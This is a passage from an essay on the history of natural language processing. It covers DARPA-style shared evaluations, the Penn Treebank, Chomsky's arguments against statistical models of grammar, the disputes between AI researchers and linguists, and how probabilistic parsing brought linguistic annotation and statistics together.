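System A scores higher than System B. In the last row, System A's designers have added a rule that fills an empty slot for the attackers with the name of the most frequently mentioned guerrilla group. The rule fills two slots, one of them correctly, and the F-measure rises. If System B's designers taught it to understand every relative clause in the reports, but none of those clauses contained a fact that belongs in the template, its score would stay at 0.57.

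This kind of scoring favours shallow methods, but shallow methods need not be statistical. FASTUS, a successful system that the research institute SRI International entered in 1992, used hand-written patterns. MUC is therefore stronger evidence that evaluation discouraged elaborate linguistic analysis than that it selected for statistical methods.

A score can also hide errors that a linguist would care about. Church and Hestness report that people who label parts of speech disagree with one another about as often as a good tagger disagrees with them. Yet some of the tagger's mistakes are ones no person would make. Automatic scoring counts these the same as reasonable differences of opinion, and Church and Hestness think this has held back work on tagging for decades. People could review the disputed cases to decide which were real errors, but the commercial benefit is too small to attract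 funding.

### The Linguistic Data Consortium and the Penn Treebank

Shared evaluations needed shared text, which was hard to get, partly because of copyright and the rights of whoever had compiled the collection. In 1989 the ACL began its Data Collection Initiative, which reassured owners with licences and distributed corpora to researchers at cost. IBM donated its English and French parliamentary proceedings that year. Dow Jones gave 30 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1987 to 1989. The CD-ROM had just made it possible to post 650 megabytes in an ordinary letter instead of shipping heavy reels of tape.

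The initiative led to the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992. Liberman headed it, and DARPA provided the start-up money. The consortium collects and distributes text, recorded speech and dictionaries in many languages.

Mitchell Marcus's team at the same university built the Penn Treebank from parts of the *Wall Street Journal* collection and the older Brown Corpus. Its funders included DARPA, research offices of the Air Force and the Army, and General Electric. To save time, the team had programs produce a first version of the annotation, which people then corrected. One program labelled the parts of speech, and Fidditch, a parser with hand-written rules, drew simple trees of the phrases. Annotators later analysed about 50,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, a million words in all, in more detail by hand.

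The treebank became the main data for research on statistical parsing. Researchers agreed to train their parsers on certain sections of the *Wall Street Journal* and test them on another, so anyone could compare a new parser with all the earlier ones without waiting for a contest. Linguistic analysis had a secure place as the standard that parsers had to reproduce, but a publishable result was usually a better way of reproducing it.

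### The common task method

Liberman calls Wayne's approach the "common task method". At first, many researchers complained that the constant tests made them feel back in kindergarten. Liberman thinks the method succeeded because it made research easier to manage. A newcomer could start with a clear task and ready-made data, and groups that shared a task could learn from one another. The scores also showed steady progress, so DARPA could justify decades of funding before there was a product that everyone wanted. The agency extended the method to document retrieval, summarisation and translation, and researchers eventually adopted it even when no sponsor asked them to.

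The statistician David Donoho drew on Liberman's account in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). Donoho reduces the method to public training data, a group of competitors trying to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their predictions on data they cannot see. He considers it the "secret sauce" of machine learning. Some kinds of research do not fit this definition. For example, a linguist who explains why two languages form questions differently has not made a prediction that the referee can score.

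Other fields changed in the same way as language research. In machine learning, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, made several datasets public online around the end of the 1980s, and researchers began to rank their methods by performance on the test portions. Computer manufacturers agreed on a standard set of speed tests in 1988. Linguists had no part in these fields, so hostility to linguistics can hardly explain the changes there.

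The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson make a more critical argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that grew out of this practice. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument that benchmarks encourage a scientific monoculture by rewarding one or two values, such as accuracy, at the expense of a broader idea of progress. If researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the record, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several approaches after about 2014, when neural networks took over. Most of those approaches were themselves statistical, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. If they are right, benchmarks helped displace some of the statistical methods that they had helped to favour over linguistic theory in the 1990s.

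### Pereira's charge against the test material

Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist who had written prize-winning papers on count-based methods, came to think that narrow tests had made those methods look better than they were. His blog essay *A (computational) linguistic farce in three acts* (*Earning My Turns*, 2017) describes the field as passing from rationalists to empiricists to neural networks. Liberman called it "wonderful" in *Computational linguistics in three acts* (Language Log, 2017), though he views evaluation much more favorably than Pereira does.

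Pereira starts from the linguist Zellig Harris's observation that the language of a technical subject differs from language in general. In a restricted subject, the same words and phrases recur, so counts from enough text cover nearly all of them. The popular test material of the period was restricted in this way. ATIS covered travel, and the Penn Treebank was largely business news. An earlier DARPA speech task, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?"

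Outside such material, counting works poorly because n-gram models cannot apply what they learn about one word to similar words. Pereira and others tried many remedies, but these either did not work or needed too much computing. According to Pereira, "a rather convenient choice of evaluations" shielded the approach from the consequences of this failure until neural networks provided a better way to generalise.

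Independent evidence supports this. Hirst reports that parsers trained on the *Wall Street Journal* often did much worse on other kinds of English, and even on the *New York Times*. Church and Hestness use the term "Godfrey's Gap", after their colleague Jack Godfrey, for the gap between a system's results in academic contests and its results on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry care about.

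But knowledge-based systems such as LUNAR and SHRDLU had also depended on narrow material. Pereira's argument explains why count-based methods lasted so long against neural networks, but it does less to explain why they beat linguistic theory in the first place. Translation is also a problem for the argument, because Pereira accepts that counting worked tolerably well there, where ordinary life supplied plenty of bilingual text.

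### What the evaluations exposed

Supporters of evaluation reply that the older way of judging systems was worse. Hirst describes knowledge-based programs of the 1970s that had tiny vocabularies. Their designers showed them handling a few examples and implied that they needed only more knowledge to be practical. Almost nobody tested this claim. Hidden test sets made it much harder to sustain, because designers could no longer choose sentences they knew their programs could handle.

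Evaluation also weakened the power of rival schools. Church and Hestness recall that ACL reviewers used to give high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the others, while in document retrieval good results could persuade a reviewer from any school. They think the problem has not entirely gone away, and that the field has replaced empty debates with a risk of "mindless metrics", where papers report better numbers but explain less.

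Defenders of evaluation can answer the charge that it deprived linguistics of support by pointing to the corpora. Sponsors paid people to analyse a million words of newspaper English because researchers needed something to train and test their parsers on. They probably wouldn't have paid for so much grammatical analysis in 1990 for its own sake. This is a fair reply about money, but the annotators were describing the structure of particular sentences. ALPAC had also wanted support for people trying to work out what theories of grammar and meaning should contain.

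### Rival explanation or missing cause

IBM's early work is a problem for any claim that government sponsors created the change. Jelinek's group took up statistical methods in the 1970s with the company's own money, more than ten years before Wayne's programme. Xiaochang Li's explanation is also financial, but it concerns IBM's wish to sell more powerful computers rather than an agency's demand for scores. At most, DARPA's evaluations explain why methods that already existed at IBM spread elsewhere.

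DARPA's way of judging research drew on earlier work by Jelinek's group. Liberman says that the group was already comparing programs on fixed test data, and that some of DARPA's efforts developed out of Jelinek's attempts to share the cost of dictionaries and corpora with outsiders. Because the people who were good at statistical methods had helped decide what would count as success, it is difficult to separate the effect of the evaluations from the effect of the methods.

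The displacement account also depends on these scores. People who say that statistics beat hand-written rules mean that it did so on tasks with measurable results. They seldom explain why those results should have decided which research continued. The sponsors' conditions provide that explanation. On this reading, the two accounts are compatible, because statistical systems won the contests by performing better and funding made the contests matter.

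They disagree about what would have happened if sponsors had kept funding theory. Church's claim that nothing else was fundable applies only to America, and Europe offers a partial test. All twelve members of the European Community supported EUROTRA, a large project to translate between nine languages, which drew heavily on theories of syntax and meaning. It ended in the early 1990s without a system that translators could use. This suggests that money alone would not have kept theory at the centre of practical translation. But ALPAC had advised governments to support linguistics without expecting it to produce a translation system, and we cannot infer from EUROTRA's failure what that would have achieved.

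## The case that linguists and AI researchers had already parted

Some researchers think that language research had already lost much of its linguistic theory by the 1980s, before IBM's methods and DARPA's evaluations could have pushed it out, and that linguists were partly responsible. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the harshest version of this charge at a meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, when he said that Noam Chomsky had blocked the development of computational linguistics since the mid-1960s. Sparck Jones (2007), who reports the remark in *What About the Linguistics?*, disagreed that anyone had blocked it. In her view NLP had "learned how to fly by the early 1970s", but with little help from the main school of linguistics. She thinks linguists and NLP researchers shared a belief in formal grammar for most of the 1960s and diverged after that.

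### Chomsky's proof about nested sentences

Chomsky did his early work on grammar in an electronics laboratory at MIT, with money from the Army, the Air Force and the Navy. He published *Three Models for the Description of Language* in 1956 in a journal of information theory. The paper defines a grammar as a device that produces all the sentences of a language and nothing else, and asks what sort of device English requires.

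The simplest candidate is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states and produces a word each time it moves from one to another. Its current state is its only memory. Chomsky showed that this is too little for sentences that contain other sentences. "If" needs a later "then", "either" needs a later "or", and any statement can go in between, including another sentence of the same kind:

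Either [if Ann comes, then Bob leaves], or [they both stay].

This sentence can go inside another "if … then", and so on without limit. The closing words have to come in the reverse order of the opening words. After "if … either … if", the machine must still produce "then", "or" and "then", while after "if … either … either" it must produce "or", "or" and "then". It therefore needs a different state for every possible series of opening words. With two choices at each level, m levels need at least 2ᵐ states, which is 8 for three levels, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. However many states the designer chooses, some deeper sentence will need more.

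Chomsky expected the reply that real sentences have a limited length. A finite-state grammar could then list every sentence, but he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be useful. However, Church rarely found more than two or three levels of embedding in real text, and a finite-state grammar needs only four states for two levels and eight for three.

### Probability and grammar

Chomsky also argued against n-gram models in particular. He compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Probably no two neighbouring words in either string had ever occurred together, so counts of word sequences give no reason to prefer one to the other. But English speakers read the first string aloud like a normal sentence and the second with a falling tone on every word. Chomsky concluded that statistical approximation was irrelevant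 to grammar. He argued that longer sequences would not help, because the model would exclude more and more grammatical sentences as improbable while still accepting many ungrammatical strings.

This argument is weaker than the proof about nesting because it works only against models that count nothing but sequences of words, which is how Chomsky defined them. A model can also count sequences of word classes. In English, adjectives often precede nouns, and verbs often follow them, so such a model would favour "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" without having seen any of its word pairs. It still would not separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, since a long, ordinary sentence can be less probable than a short, nonsensical one. Chomsky was right that probability and grammaticality are different, but he was too quick to conclude that statistics carry no information about grammar.

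By the end of the 1960s Chomsky had gone further, calling the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, as the philosopher Quine (1970) quotes him in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. Chomsky argued that no evidence could distinguish the probability of his saying a given English sentence from that of his saying a given Japanese one. He was criticizing the philosophical idea that a language consists of dispositions to speak, but the remark applied equally to the engineers' models.

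Quine answered that Chomsky had left out the circumstances. Nobody measures a substance's solubility by the chance that it will dissolve whether or not it is in water. A speech recogniser always has circumstances to work with, because it has just received a sound. It only has to decide which of the few sentences that fit the sound is the most probable.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky could set frequency aside because he wanted to describe competence, not performance. An article in The New York Review of Books compared performance, as he saw it, to the tip of an iceberg of competence, its shape distorted by factors irrelevant to linguistics. But a program that transcribes speech has to handle those distortions.

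In *The Goals of Linguistic Theory Revisited* (1973), Roger Schank and Yorick Wilks, AI researchers at Stanford, argued that the distinction protected grammars from being proved wrong. They pointed out that Chomsky excluded utterances with grammatical mistakes from his data, although the grammar under test determined what counted as a mistake. If a grammar has no rule allowing "It's me" and somebody says it, the linguist can call it an error and keep the grammar.

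The charge is overstated. In 1956 Chomsky proposed testing grammars on clear cases, such as "John ate a sandwich" and "Sandwich a ate John". A grammar that gets these wrong has failed, whatever its author says about mistakes. The charge is more convincing when speakers disagree about a sentence.

Quine imagined two Danish schools that teach English with different sets of rules. Both sets allow exactly the same sentences, so the pupils end up sounding alike. Chomsky held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules, so only one of two such grammars can be right. Quine did not rule this out, but he wanted to know what evidence could decide between them.

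### Rules that ran in one direction

Transformational grammar, Chomsky's theory at the time, was also hard to use in a program that reads sentences, because the program has to work in the opposite direction from the rules. The rules first build a deep structure for a sentence and then transform it into the words that people hear. Charniak's *Six Topics in Search of a Parser* (1981) gives the example "Jack wants to go to the store". Its deep structure mentions Jack twice, roughly "Jack wants Jack to go to the store". A rule deletes the second "Jack" because it matches the first and because "want" permits the deletion. A program that reads the sentence finds only one "Jack" and must work out that another is missing, and from where.

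Schank and Wilks complained that linguists had given no procedure for getting from a sentence to its meaning. They wrote that going from sound back to meaning was mathematically impossible if a grammar allowed deletions, and would still take far too much trial and error if it did not. They also said that nobody had a complete grammar to offer programmers. Linguists worked out in their heads what a sentence meant before writing down its structure, and that was the step that was hardest to program.

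Some people tried to build transformational parsers anyway, including Stan Petrick, the linguist who later promised Jelinek's group a "little grammar". Sparck Jones did not consider transformational parsing a useful line of work, and thought Woods's method, used in LUNAR, was much more productive.

But at least one successful program did use the theory, after a lot of reworking. Mitchell Marcus, who later led the Penn Treebank project, wrote a parser called Parsifal whose rules worked from the words towards the deep structure. As Charniak describes it, Parsifal could look at up to three words or phrases before deciding where to attach them. After "Jack wants", it checked for "to" and an infinitive, checked that "want" allows a missing subject, and put the subject back.

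### Meaning before syntax

AI researchers also disagreed among themselves about how much grammar a program needed. Schank had a doctorate in linguistics, but Hirst quotes him as writing in 1975 that his group had "never been convinced of the need for grammars at all". In 1969, Schank and Tesler had already described a parser designed to find a sentence's meaning instead of its syntactic structure. Schank represented meanings in a system called conceptual dependency, which breaks verbs down into a small set of basic elements. His group added scripts, descriptions of how familiar events such as a restaurant meal usually go, so that a program could infer what a story left out.

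The 1969 parser still used rules that started from English syntax. When a sentence was ambiguous, the parser often ranked no reading above the others, although people clearly preferred one. Schank therefore decided to let the meaning of the first part of a sentence guide the interpretation of the rest.

Schank, Lebowitz and Birnbaum, in *An Integrated Understander* (1980), took this further with a program that read newspaper stories about terrorism. Their example was a report that "a small twin engine airplane" carrying federal marshals and a convicted murderer had crashed at O'Hare Airport. In their account, a reader stores "small twin engine" almost without examining it until "airplane" arrives. "Carrying" also needs little attention, because people mentioned with an airplane are usually inside it. The reader therefore has more time for the murderer and the crash. They were milder about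 syntax than Schank had been in 1975, saying they had never expected to avoid it altogether, only to depend on it much less.

Charniak thought their best argument was that people understand ungrammatical sentences. A parser that insists on correct agreement will reject "The boys is hungry" and pass nothing on for interpretation. But he also gave the examples "The fish is hungry" and "The fish are hungry". Only the verb shows whether there is more than one fish, so a program that ignores agreement loses part of the meaning. His solution was to keep a strict grammar but have the parser apply the rule that fitted best, even if the fit was poor. Given "Jack wants go to the store", his parser supplied the missing "to" and carried on.

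According to Hirst, it was obvious by the early 1980s that systems with little or no syntax had failed. AI researchers therefore had their own reasons to return to grammar.

### The quarrel in *Cognition*

The dispute became open in 1976, when the linguists Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein published *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence*, a 78-page attack on AI research, in the journal *Cognition*. They argued that a scientific theory of language has to explain how human language is organised and how people acquire it. AI researchers mostly wanted a usable system, which doesn't have to explain either.

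Dresher and Hornstein then examined the best-known work. They argued that SHRDLU was good at limited tasks precisely because it avoided the questions that mattered or settled them arbitrarily. Minsky had proposed that people store knowledge of familiar situations in "frames", structures with a fixed part and slots to fill in. They objected that he never specified which frames were possible or which parts could change, and found "no theory of anything at all". They also argued that each of Schank's diagrams of meaning explained nothing, because it was one of infinitely many he could have drawn.

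The criticism of SHRDLU is fair as a judgement of what the program explains. It proved that one set of rules was enough for a table of toy blocks, but did not show which rules reflected facts about English and which were merely convenient with a vocabulary of 200 words. Sparck Jones (1996) makes a similar point from the computing side in *How much has information technology contributed to linguistics?* She strongly favoured testing theories in working systems, but admitted that a system may succeed because its subject is narrow or because its builders are good at improvising.

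Dresher and Hornstein's objection to Schank's diagrams was weaker, because Quine had already raised much the same difficulty about generative grammar. If two grammars allow the same sentences, but one divides the sentence ABC into AB and C and the other divides it into A and BC, a linguist who prefers one also has to say why.

Winograd replied in 1977, as did Schank and Robert Wilensky. The title of Winograd's reply, *On Some Contested Suppositions of Generative Linguistics about the Scientific Study of Language*, indicates that he attacked Dresher and Hornstein's requirements for any science of language as the assumptions of one school.

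Schank and Wilks had made the positive case for AI four years earlier. They argued that understanding words in context and drawing inferences from them are basic human abilities, and that linguists should study the procedures people use to do this. They wanted a theory that was connected to memory and could both analyse and produce sentences. This is a good answer to the claim that AI researchers were asking unscientific questions, since how people understand a sentence is as much a question about language as how they learn grammar. It does not answer the complaint that particular proposals, such as frames, were too loose to test.

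### Grammars built for computers

Dresher and Hornstein also criticized Ronald Kaplan, who worked on the kind of parser that LUNAR used. In 1982 Kaplan and the linguist Joan Bresnan published lexical-functional grammar (LFG), which represents relations such as subject and object separately from the arrangement of phrases. Their collaboration suggests that linguists and AI researchers had not parted for good in 1976.

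It was also one of several such grammars. In 1985 Gerald Gazdar and colleagues published generalized phrase structure grammar (GPSG), which did without transformations. Head-driven phrase structure grammar (HPSG) followed and put much more of the information in the dictionary entries. Aravind Joshi's tree-adjoining grammar, which dates from 1975, builds sentences by combining small trees. In categorial grammar, each word's category determines what it can combine with. Sparck Jones (1996) notes that the developers of such grammars cared whether a computer could use them in practice, not only in principle. In *Foundational Issues in Natural Language Processing*, Sells, Shieber and Wasow similarly treat linguistic theory, the mathematics of grammars and building language systems as closely related work.

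Many of the parsers for these grammars relied on unification, an operation that combines two partial descriptions if they are compatible. Charniak's hungry fish can show how it works. Suppose "boys" is marked as plural in the dictionary, the number of "fish" is left blank, and "is" is listed as taking a singular subject and "are" a plural one (ignoring "you are"). The sentence rule then requires only that the description of the subject unify with the verb's requirements for its subject.

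| Sentence | Subject's number | Number the verb requires | Result of unification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys are hungry | plural | plural | plural |
| The boys is hungry | plural | singular | failure |
| The fish is hungry | blank | singular | singular, so one fish |
| The fish are hungry | blank | plural | plural, so several fish |

The same operation rejects the bad sentence and fills in the missing information about the fish. The rule works whether the program looks at the subject or the verb first, so a parser and a program that produces sentences can share it. This removed much of the problem that Schank and Wilks had found in transformational grammar. But it did not account for people's ability to understand "The boys is hungry", which a strict unification grammar rejects.

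Hirst reports that Martin Kay and Alain Colmerauer independently developed unification in the late 1970s and gave it the same name. Kay was working on grammar, and Colmerauer was applying logic and automatic theorem-proving to parsing and translation. Unification became part of the basis of Prolog, a programming language in which a grammar could serve almost directly as a parser.

These contacts explain how people can remember the 1980s as a time of close cooperation while Sparck Jones (2007) remembers NLP advancing without mainstream linguistics, by which she meant Chomsky's school. The closest cooperation was with linguists who had developed alternatives to his transformations, and she thought that even their grammars had increasingly evolved independently in computing.

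### What each field wanted from the other

Chomsky's school moved away from detailed systems of rules and began to look for general principles that all languages share, with a limited number of settings, called parameters, that differ between them. Sparck Jones (2007) accepted that this might offer insight into the fundamentals of language, but did not expect it to give programmers anything they could readily use. In 1996 she had written that a linguist can study compound nouns in isolation, but somebody building a system needs an account that fits in with the rest of the grammar. Often, she wrote, the linguist's account depended on incompatible assumptions or was "a mere sketch with voids of raw canvas".

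Generative linguists do not accept that the incompleteness of their theories is a fault. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, Chomsky (2007) responded to a history of cognitive science that, he wrote, gave him the role of "the demon who almost destroyed the field". He replied that no science could meet the demand for a full account of universal grammar, the principles common to all human languages. Sparck Jones herself allowed that theorists may reasonably work from a few critical examples without covering a whole language. An incomplete theory can be scientifically respectable, but it is of little use to a programmer whose system has to process every sentence it receives.

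She was less forgiving about linguists' lack of interest in computing. In 2007 she wrote that a respectable linguistics journal she received three times a year was full of examples from many languages but hardly ever included anything on computing. One of the 22 chapters in a 1996 handbook of semantics was computational. She thought the underlying reason was that mainstream linguists, unlike computational linguists, do not study processes, such as how a reader settles on one sense of an ambiguous word.

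In her 1996 essay she argued that the separation was hurting both fields. Linguists with a theory of how word senses differ could test it in a translation program, and just writing the program would force them to be specific, since "humans can rely on hand waving, but machines can't". System builders kept taking up topics such as conversation and discovering late that linguists had already made progress on them. She blamed some linguists for avoiding logic and technology, and computing people for arrogance and ignorance of language. The computing people's programs were often crude by linguists' standards, and they had ignored languages such as Huichol, spoken in Mexico.

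By 2007 she had concluded that NLP did not need mainstream linguistics to make progress. But she worried about the growing number of researchers who were trained in mathematics instead of language and might become absorbed in refining statistical techniques for their own sake.

### The old quarrel and the 1990s

The earlier rift helps explain why so few linguists joined the statistical work. Chomsky had taught them for thirty years that sentence probabilities were irrelevant to grammar, and good engineering results would not change their minds. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig lists as Chomsky's first objection that statistical models have succeeded as engineering, but that this has no bearing on science. The rift also helps explain why IBM's group found no grammar of English that could simply replace trigrams.

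The quarrel between linguists and AI researchers does much less to explain the timing of the shift to statistical methods. It peaked in the mid-1970s, and the grammars that followed addressed several of the AI researchers' complaints. LFG and HPSG were explicit, their designers meant computers to use them, and linguists were still working on them when statistical methods arrived. If the old hostility had caused the change of the 1990s, these grammars should have largely escaped it, but they lost their central place in NLP too. So did Schank's approach, which owed almost nothing to Chomsky. All these systems relied on knowledge that people had written by hand.

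## The case that linguistics stayed and changed its role

After statistical methods arrived, people still wrote down grammatical knowledge by hand, but they now attached it to sentences in a corpus instead of putting it into programs. Those who deny a lasting split start from this fact. Johnson (2009), in *How the statistical revolution changes (computational) linguistics*, notes that linguists write the grammars for grammar-based parsers and annotate the corpora for statistical ones. Johnson therefore considers it "basically false" that statistical parsers draw less on linguistics than the grammar-based parsers of the 1980s did.

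Church also came to doubt his own picture of rival camps taking turns. Church and Liberman called the metaphors of pendulums and rebellions "unfortunate", because the field had always mixed several approaches in changing proportions. On this view, linguists stopped writing the programs and began supplying their training data and tests. Statistical models also gave linguists new ways to study language.

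### What an annotator decides

The Penn Treebank is the main example. According to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, in *The Penn Treebank*, the project labelled the parts of speech in about 7 million words between 1989 and 1996, and analysed over 2 million words in its more detailed style. They illustrate that style with "Chris wants to throw the ball". Slightly simplified, the annotated sentence looks like this:

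(S (NP₁ Chris) (VP wants (S (NP₁ —) (VP to (VP throw (NP the ball))))))

S stands for a clause, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase, and the dash for an unpronounced subject. To produce this line, an annotator has to answer several questions or check a program's answers to them.

| Question | Answer for this sentence |
|---|---|
| What part of speech is each word? | "Wants" is a present-tense verb with a singular subject, "throw" is a base form, and "to" has a label of its own |
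| Which words form phrases? | "The ball" is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase "throw the ball" |
| Is "to throw the ball" a clause or only a verb phrase? | A clause, with an unpronounced subject |
| Who would do the throwing? | Chris, so both noun phrases get the number 1 |
| What is the clause doing in the sentence? | It is what Chris wants, so it belongs inside the verb phrase of "wants" |

Linguists disagree about the third answer. Generative linguists in Chomsky's tradition assume an unpronounced subject, while those who use lexical-functional grammar do not, and instead record separately that Chris is the subject of both verbs. The annotated tree thus contains much the same information as the deep structure that Charniak described for "Jack wants to go to the store". *Bracketing Guidelines for Treebank II Style* (Bies, Ferguson and colleagues, 1995), the annotators' manual, also has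 sections on other topics from generative grammar, such as the parasitic gap. An example is "the report that I filed without reading", where "reading" lacks an object only because "filed" does too.

The needs of statistical methods also influenced the grammar. Taylor and colleagues started from the labels of the older Brown Corpus but cut them to 36 part-of-speech labels, because a program cannot learn much from a label that rarely appears. They dropped distinctions that a reader could recover from the word itself or from its place in the tree.

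The distinction between a verb's arguments and its adjuncts also failed in practice. In "Chris put the ball in the box yesterday", syntacticians call "in the box" an argument and "yesterday" an adjunct. The team wanted to mark this difference throughout, and in simple sentences it was easy. But they could not find a reliable test for many verbs in real text, so after many attempts they gave up and labelled a few clear roles instead, including time, place and direction.

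### From trees to probabilities

A program can read a grammar off such trees. The sentence about Chris contains three verb phrases, and each gives a different rule: a verb followed by a clause ("wants …"), "to" followed by a verb phrase, and a verb followed by a noun phrase ("throw the ball"). To estimate a rule's probability, the program divides the number of times the rule occurs by the number of phrases of that type:

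P(VP → verb NP) = C(VP → verb NP) / C(VP)

If 30 of the 100 verb phrases in a treebank consist of a verb and a noun phrase, the rule for that structure gets a probability of 0.3. The arithmetic is the same as in an n-gram model, but the program counts pieces of grammatical structure instead of neighbouring words.

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, so a parser can choose between readings by comparing the probabilities of their trees. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either the speaker or the man may have the telescope. In the table, PP stands for the prepositional phrase "with the telescope", and the probabilities are invented. The table omits rules that occur in both trees because they don't affect the choice.

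| Who has the telescope | Rules found only in this tree | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | VP → verb NP PP (0.1) | 0.1 |
| The man | VP → verb NP (0.3), NP → NP PP (0.2) | 0.06 |

The parser decides that the speaker used the telescope to see the man. Because its rules contain no particular words, it would also decide that the speaker used a beard to see "the man with the beard". In the 1990s, designers added the head of each phrase to the rules, so that the parser could learn which nouns go with "saw" and which with "man". Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, describes the resulting parsers as "lexically based stochastic generative grammars". They relied on the linguistic notion of a head, and some also relied on the distinction between arguments and adjuncts.

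Linguistic knowledge can also enter unnoticed through the labels in the training data. Johnson added a feature for subject-verb agreement to a statistical parser and found no measurable effect. The parser already used the labels of related words, and the treebank's labels distinguish singular from plural.

### PropBank and Universal Dependencies

Later projects annotated text with other concepts from linguistic theory. PropBank added the roles of participants in an event to the Penn Treebank. Taylor and colleagues had found it very difficult to define a general set of roles that worked for even a few paragraphs of text. PropBank therefore numbers the roles separately for each verb. For "break", one number stands for the breaker and another for the thing broken. "The window" has the same role in "Chris broke the window" and "The window broke", although it is the object in the first sentence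 and the subject in the second.

Universal Dependencies (UD) is a scheme for annotating the grammar of many languages in the same way. Annotators link each word to the word it depends on, instead of grouping words into phrases. In "the keys to the cabinet", they make "to" depend on "cabinet", whereas most generative linguists would treat "to" as the head of its phrase. The UD analysis makes English easier to compare with languages such as Finnish, which often put the same information in an ending on the noun. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, report that UD covers over 150 languages and call it an applied linguistic theory.

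### Adding probabilities to a grammar

Treebanks show that engineers could use grammar in statistical systems. In *Statistical Methods and Linguistics* (1996), Abney argued that linguists also need probabilities for their own purposes. Abney was writing for linguists, and thought most of them were either unaware of the statistical work or hostile to it.

One of Abney's examples is the string "the a are of I", which can be a noun phrase even though it looks like nonsense. An are is a unit of area, a hundredth of a hectare. If surveyors labeled large pieces of land with capital letters and one-are plots with lowercase letters, they could use the phrase to mean plot a in piece I. A grammar that allows this will also allow "the cows are grazing in the meadow" as a noun phrase about an are of land, a reading nobody notices. The number of such readings multiplies with the length of the sentence,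 and an ordinary sentence can have hundreds.

A linguist could try to exclude these unwanted readings with stricter rules. Abney compares this to squeezing a balloon, because each new prohibition also rules out some good sentence elsewhere. The alternative is to keep all the rules and give each a weight. "John walks" can be a sentence, or a noun phrase meaning some walks associated with John. If the rules behind the noun phrase have low weights, the grammar correctly predicts that people will hear only the sentence. Abney therefore presents probabilities as an addition to an ordinary grammar.

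Weights also help describe how grammars change. The frequencies of different structures in children's speech appear to shift over months, whereas learning a grammar one rule at a time should cause an abrupt change with each new rule. Abney suggests that a child keeps using an old rule alongside the new one while the old rule's probability falls to zero. A community can change its grammar in a similar way over decades or centuries.

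A generative linguist might object that all this concerns performance. Abney answers that linguists have always treated people's judgements of whether a sentence is ambiguous as data about grammar, and that "performance" has become a name for whatever the grammar leaves out. His argument is convincing for ambiguity, which a theory of grammar ought to predict, but it does not show that every linguist must use probabilities. Abney concedes that probabilistic methods are probably of little use to someone who studies only an idealised adult speaker in a uniform community, as Chomsky proposed.

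Abney's essay opens *The Balancing Act*, a collection edited by Klavans and Resnik (1996) that grew out of a workshop at the ACL's 1994 meeting. The other chapters show that researchers were already combining linguistics and statistics in varied ways. Tokunaga's review of the book describes Béatrice Daille's chapter on finding technical terms in French telecommunications texts. Daille's program first picked out word sequences with a suitable grammatical pattern, such as a noun and an adjective, and then ranked them by more than ten statistical measures. Simple frequency worked best, apparently because the grammatical patterns had already removed most of the bad candidates. In another chapter, Shyam Kapur and Robin Clark used a corpus to set the word-order parameters in Chomsky's theory of universal grammar.

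### "Colorless green ideas" in a statistical model

Pereira tested Chomsky's claim that no statistical model could tell "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from its reverse. Pereira used a bigram model with 16 hidden classes of words. For a word x and a possible next word y, it calculates:

P(y | x) = the sum, over all classes c, of P(c | x) × P(y | c)

The model uses the current word to predict a class, and the class to predict the next word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an ordinary bigram model has to learn a number for each of 100 million word pairs, while the class model needs only 160,000 numbers to predict classes from words and another 160,000 to predict words from classes. Because many words share a class, the class model can give a sensible probability to a word pair that does not appear in its training data.

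After training on newspaper text, the model made Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. This refutes his claim that a statistical model would treat the two strings as equally improbable. But it does little to show that engineers needed linguists, since the model learned word classes from the text without being given labels for nouns or verbs.

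Pereira wanted to combine the two traditions in a new version of Zellig Harris's programme, which had linked grammatical structure to the likelihood that particular words occur together. Ideas from grammar would limit the kinds of model a learner considers, and statistical methods would fit a model of one of those kinds to the data.

### Rules that a sentence can break

Johnson thinks the statistical revolution changed what people expected a grammar to do in a parser. The grammars of the 1980s made a "closed-world assumption" that any analysis the rules do not produce is ungrammatical. A statistical parser usually makes an "open-world assumption" that every analysis has some probability, however small. A closed-world parser might reject "man bites dog" for its missing articles, but an application needs the parser's best guess about who bit whom.

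Johnson suggests two ways to keep the grammar and still get that guess. One is to treat the input as a distorted version of a grammatical sentence, here "a man bites a dog", and search for the most probable original, as IBM's speech recognisers did with sounds. The other is to turn the grammar's rules into penalties. The parser could then still analyse "The boys is hungry", which a unification grammar rejects, but would apply a penalty for disagreement, estimated from data. This keeps the linguist's agreement rule and answers Schank's old complaint that people understand sentences that break it.

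Yet Johnson did not expect theoretical linguistics to become more important in engineering, and thought that NLP drew far more on statistics and machine learning. He pointed out that engineers can build good bridges with Newtonian mechanics, and that this is no evidence for or against quantum mechanics.

### The turn to data within linguistics

Linguists had meanwhile begun to use statistical methods themselves. By 2009, psycholinguists were using probabilistic grammars to predict how people process sentences, and one of them had used a statistical parser to help explain brain scans of people listening to language. Others built models of how children find the boundaries between words in continuous speech. Sharon Goldwater and colleagues, including Johnson, showed that such a model does better if it accounts for relations between neighbouring words.

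Johnson hoped that this work could settle old arguments about what children know at birth. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar G, given the sentences D that a child has heard, is proportional to:

P(D | G) × P(G)

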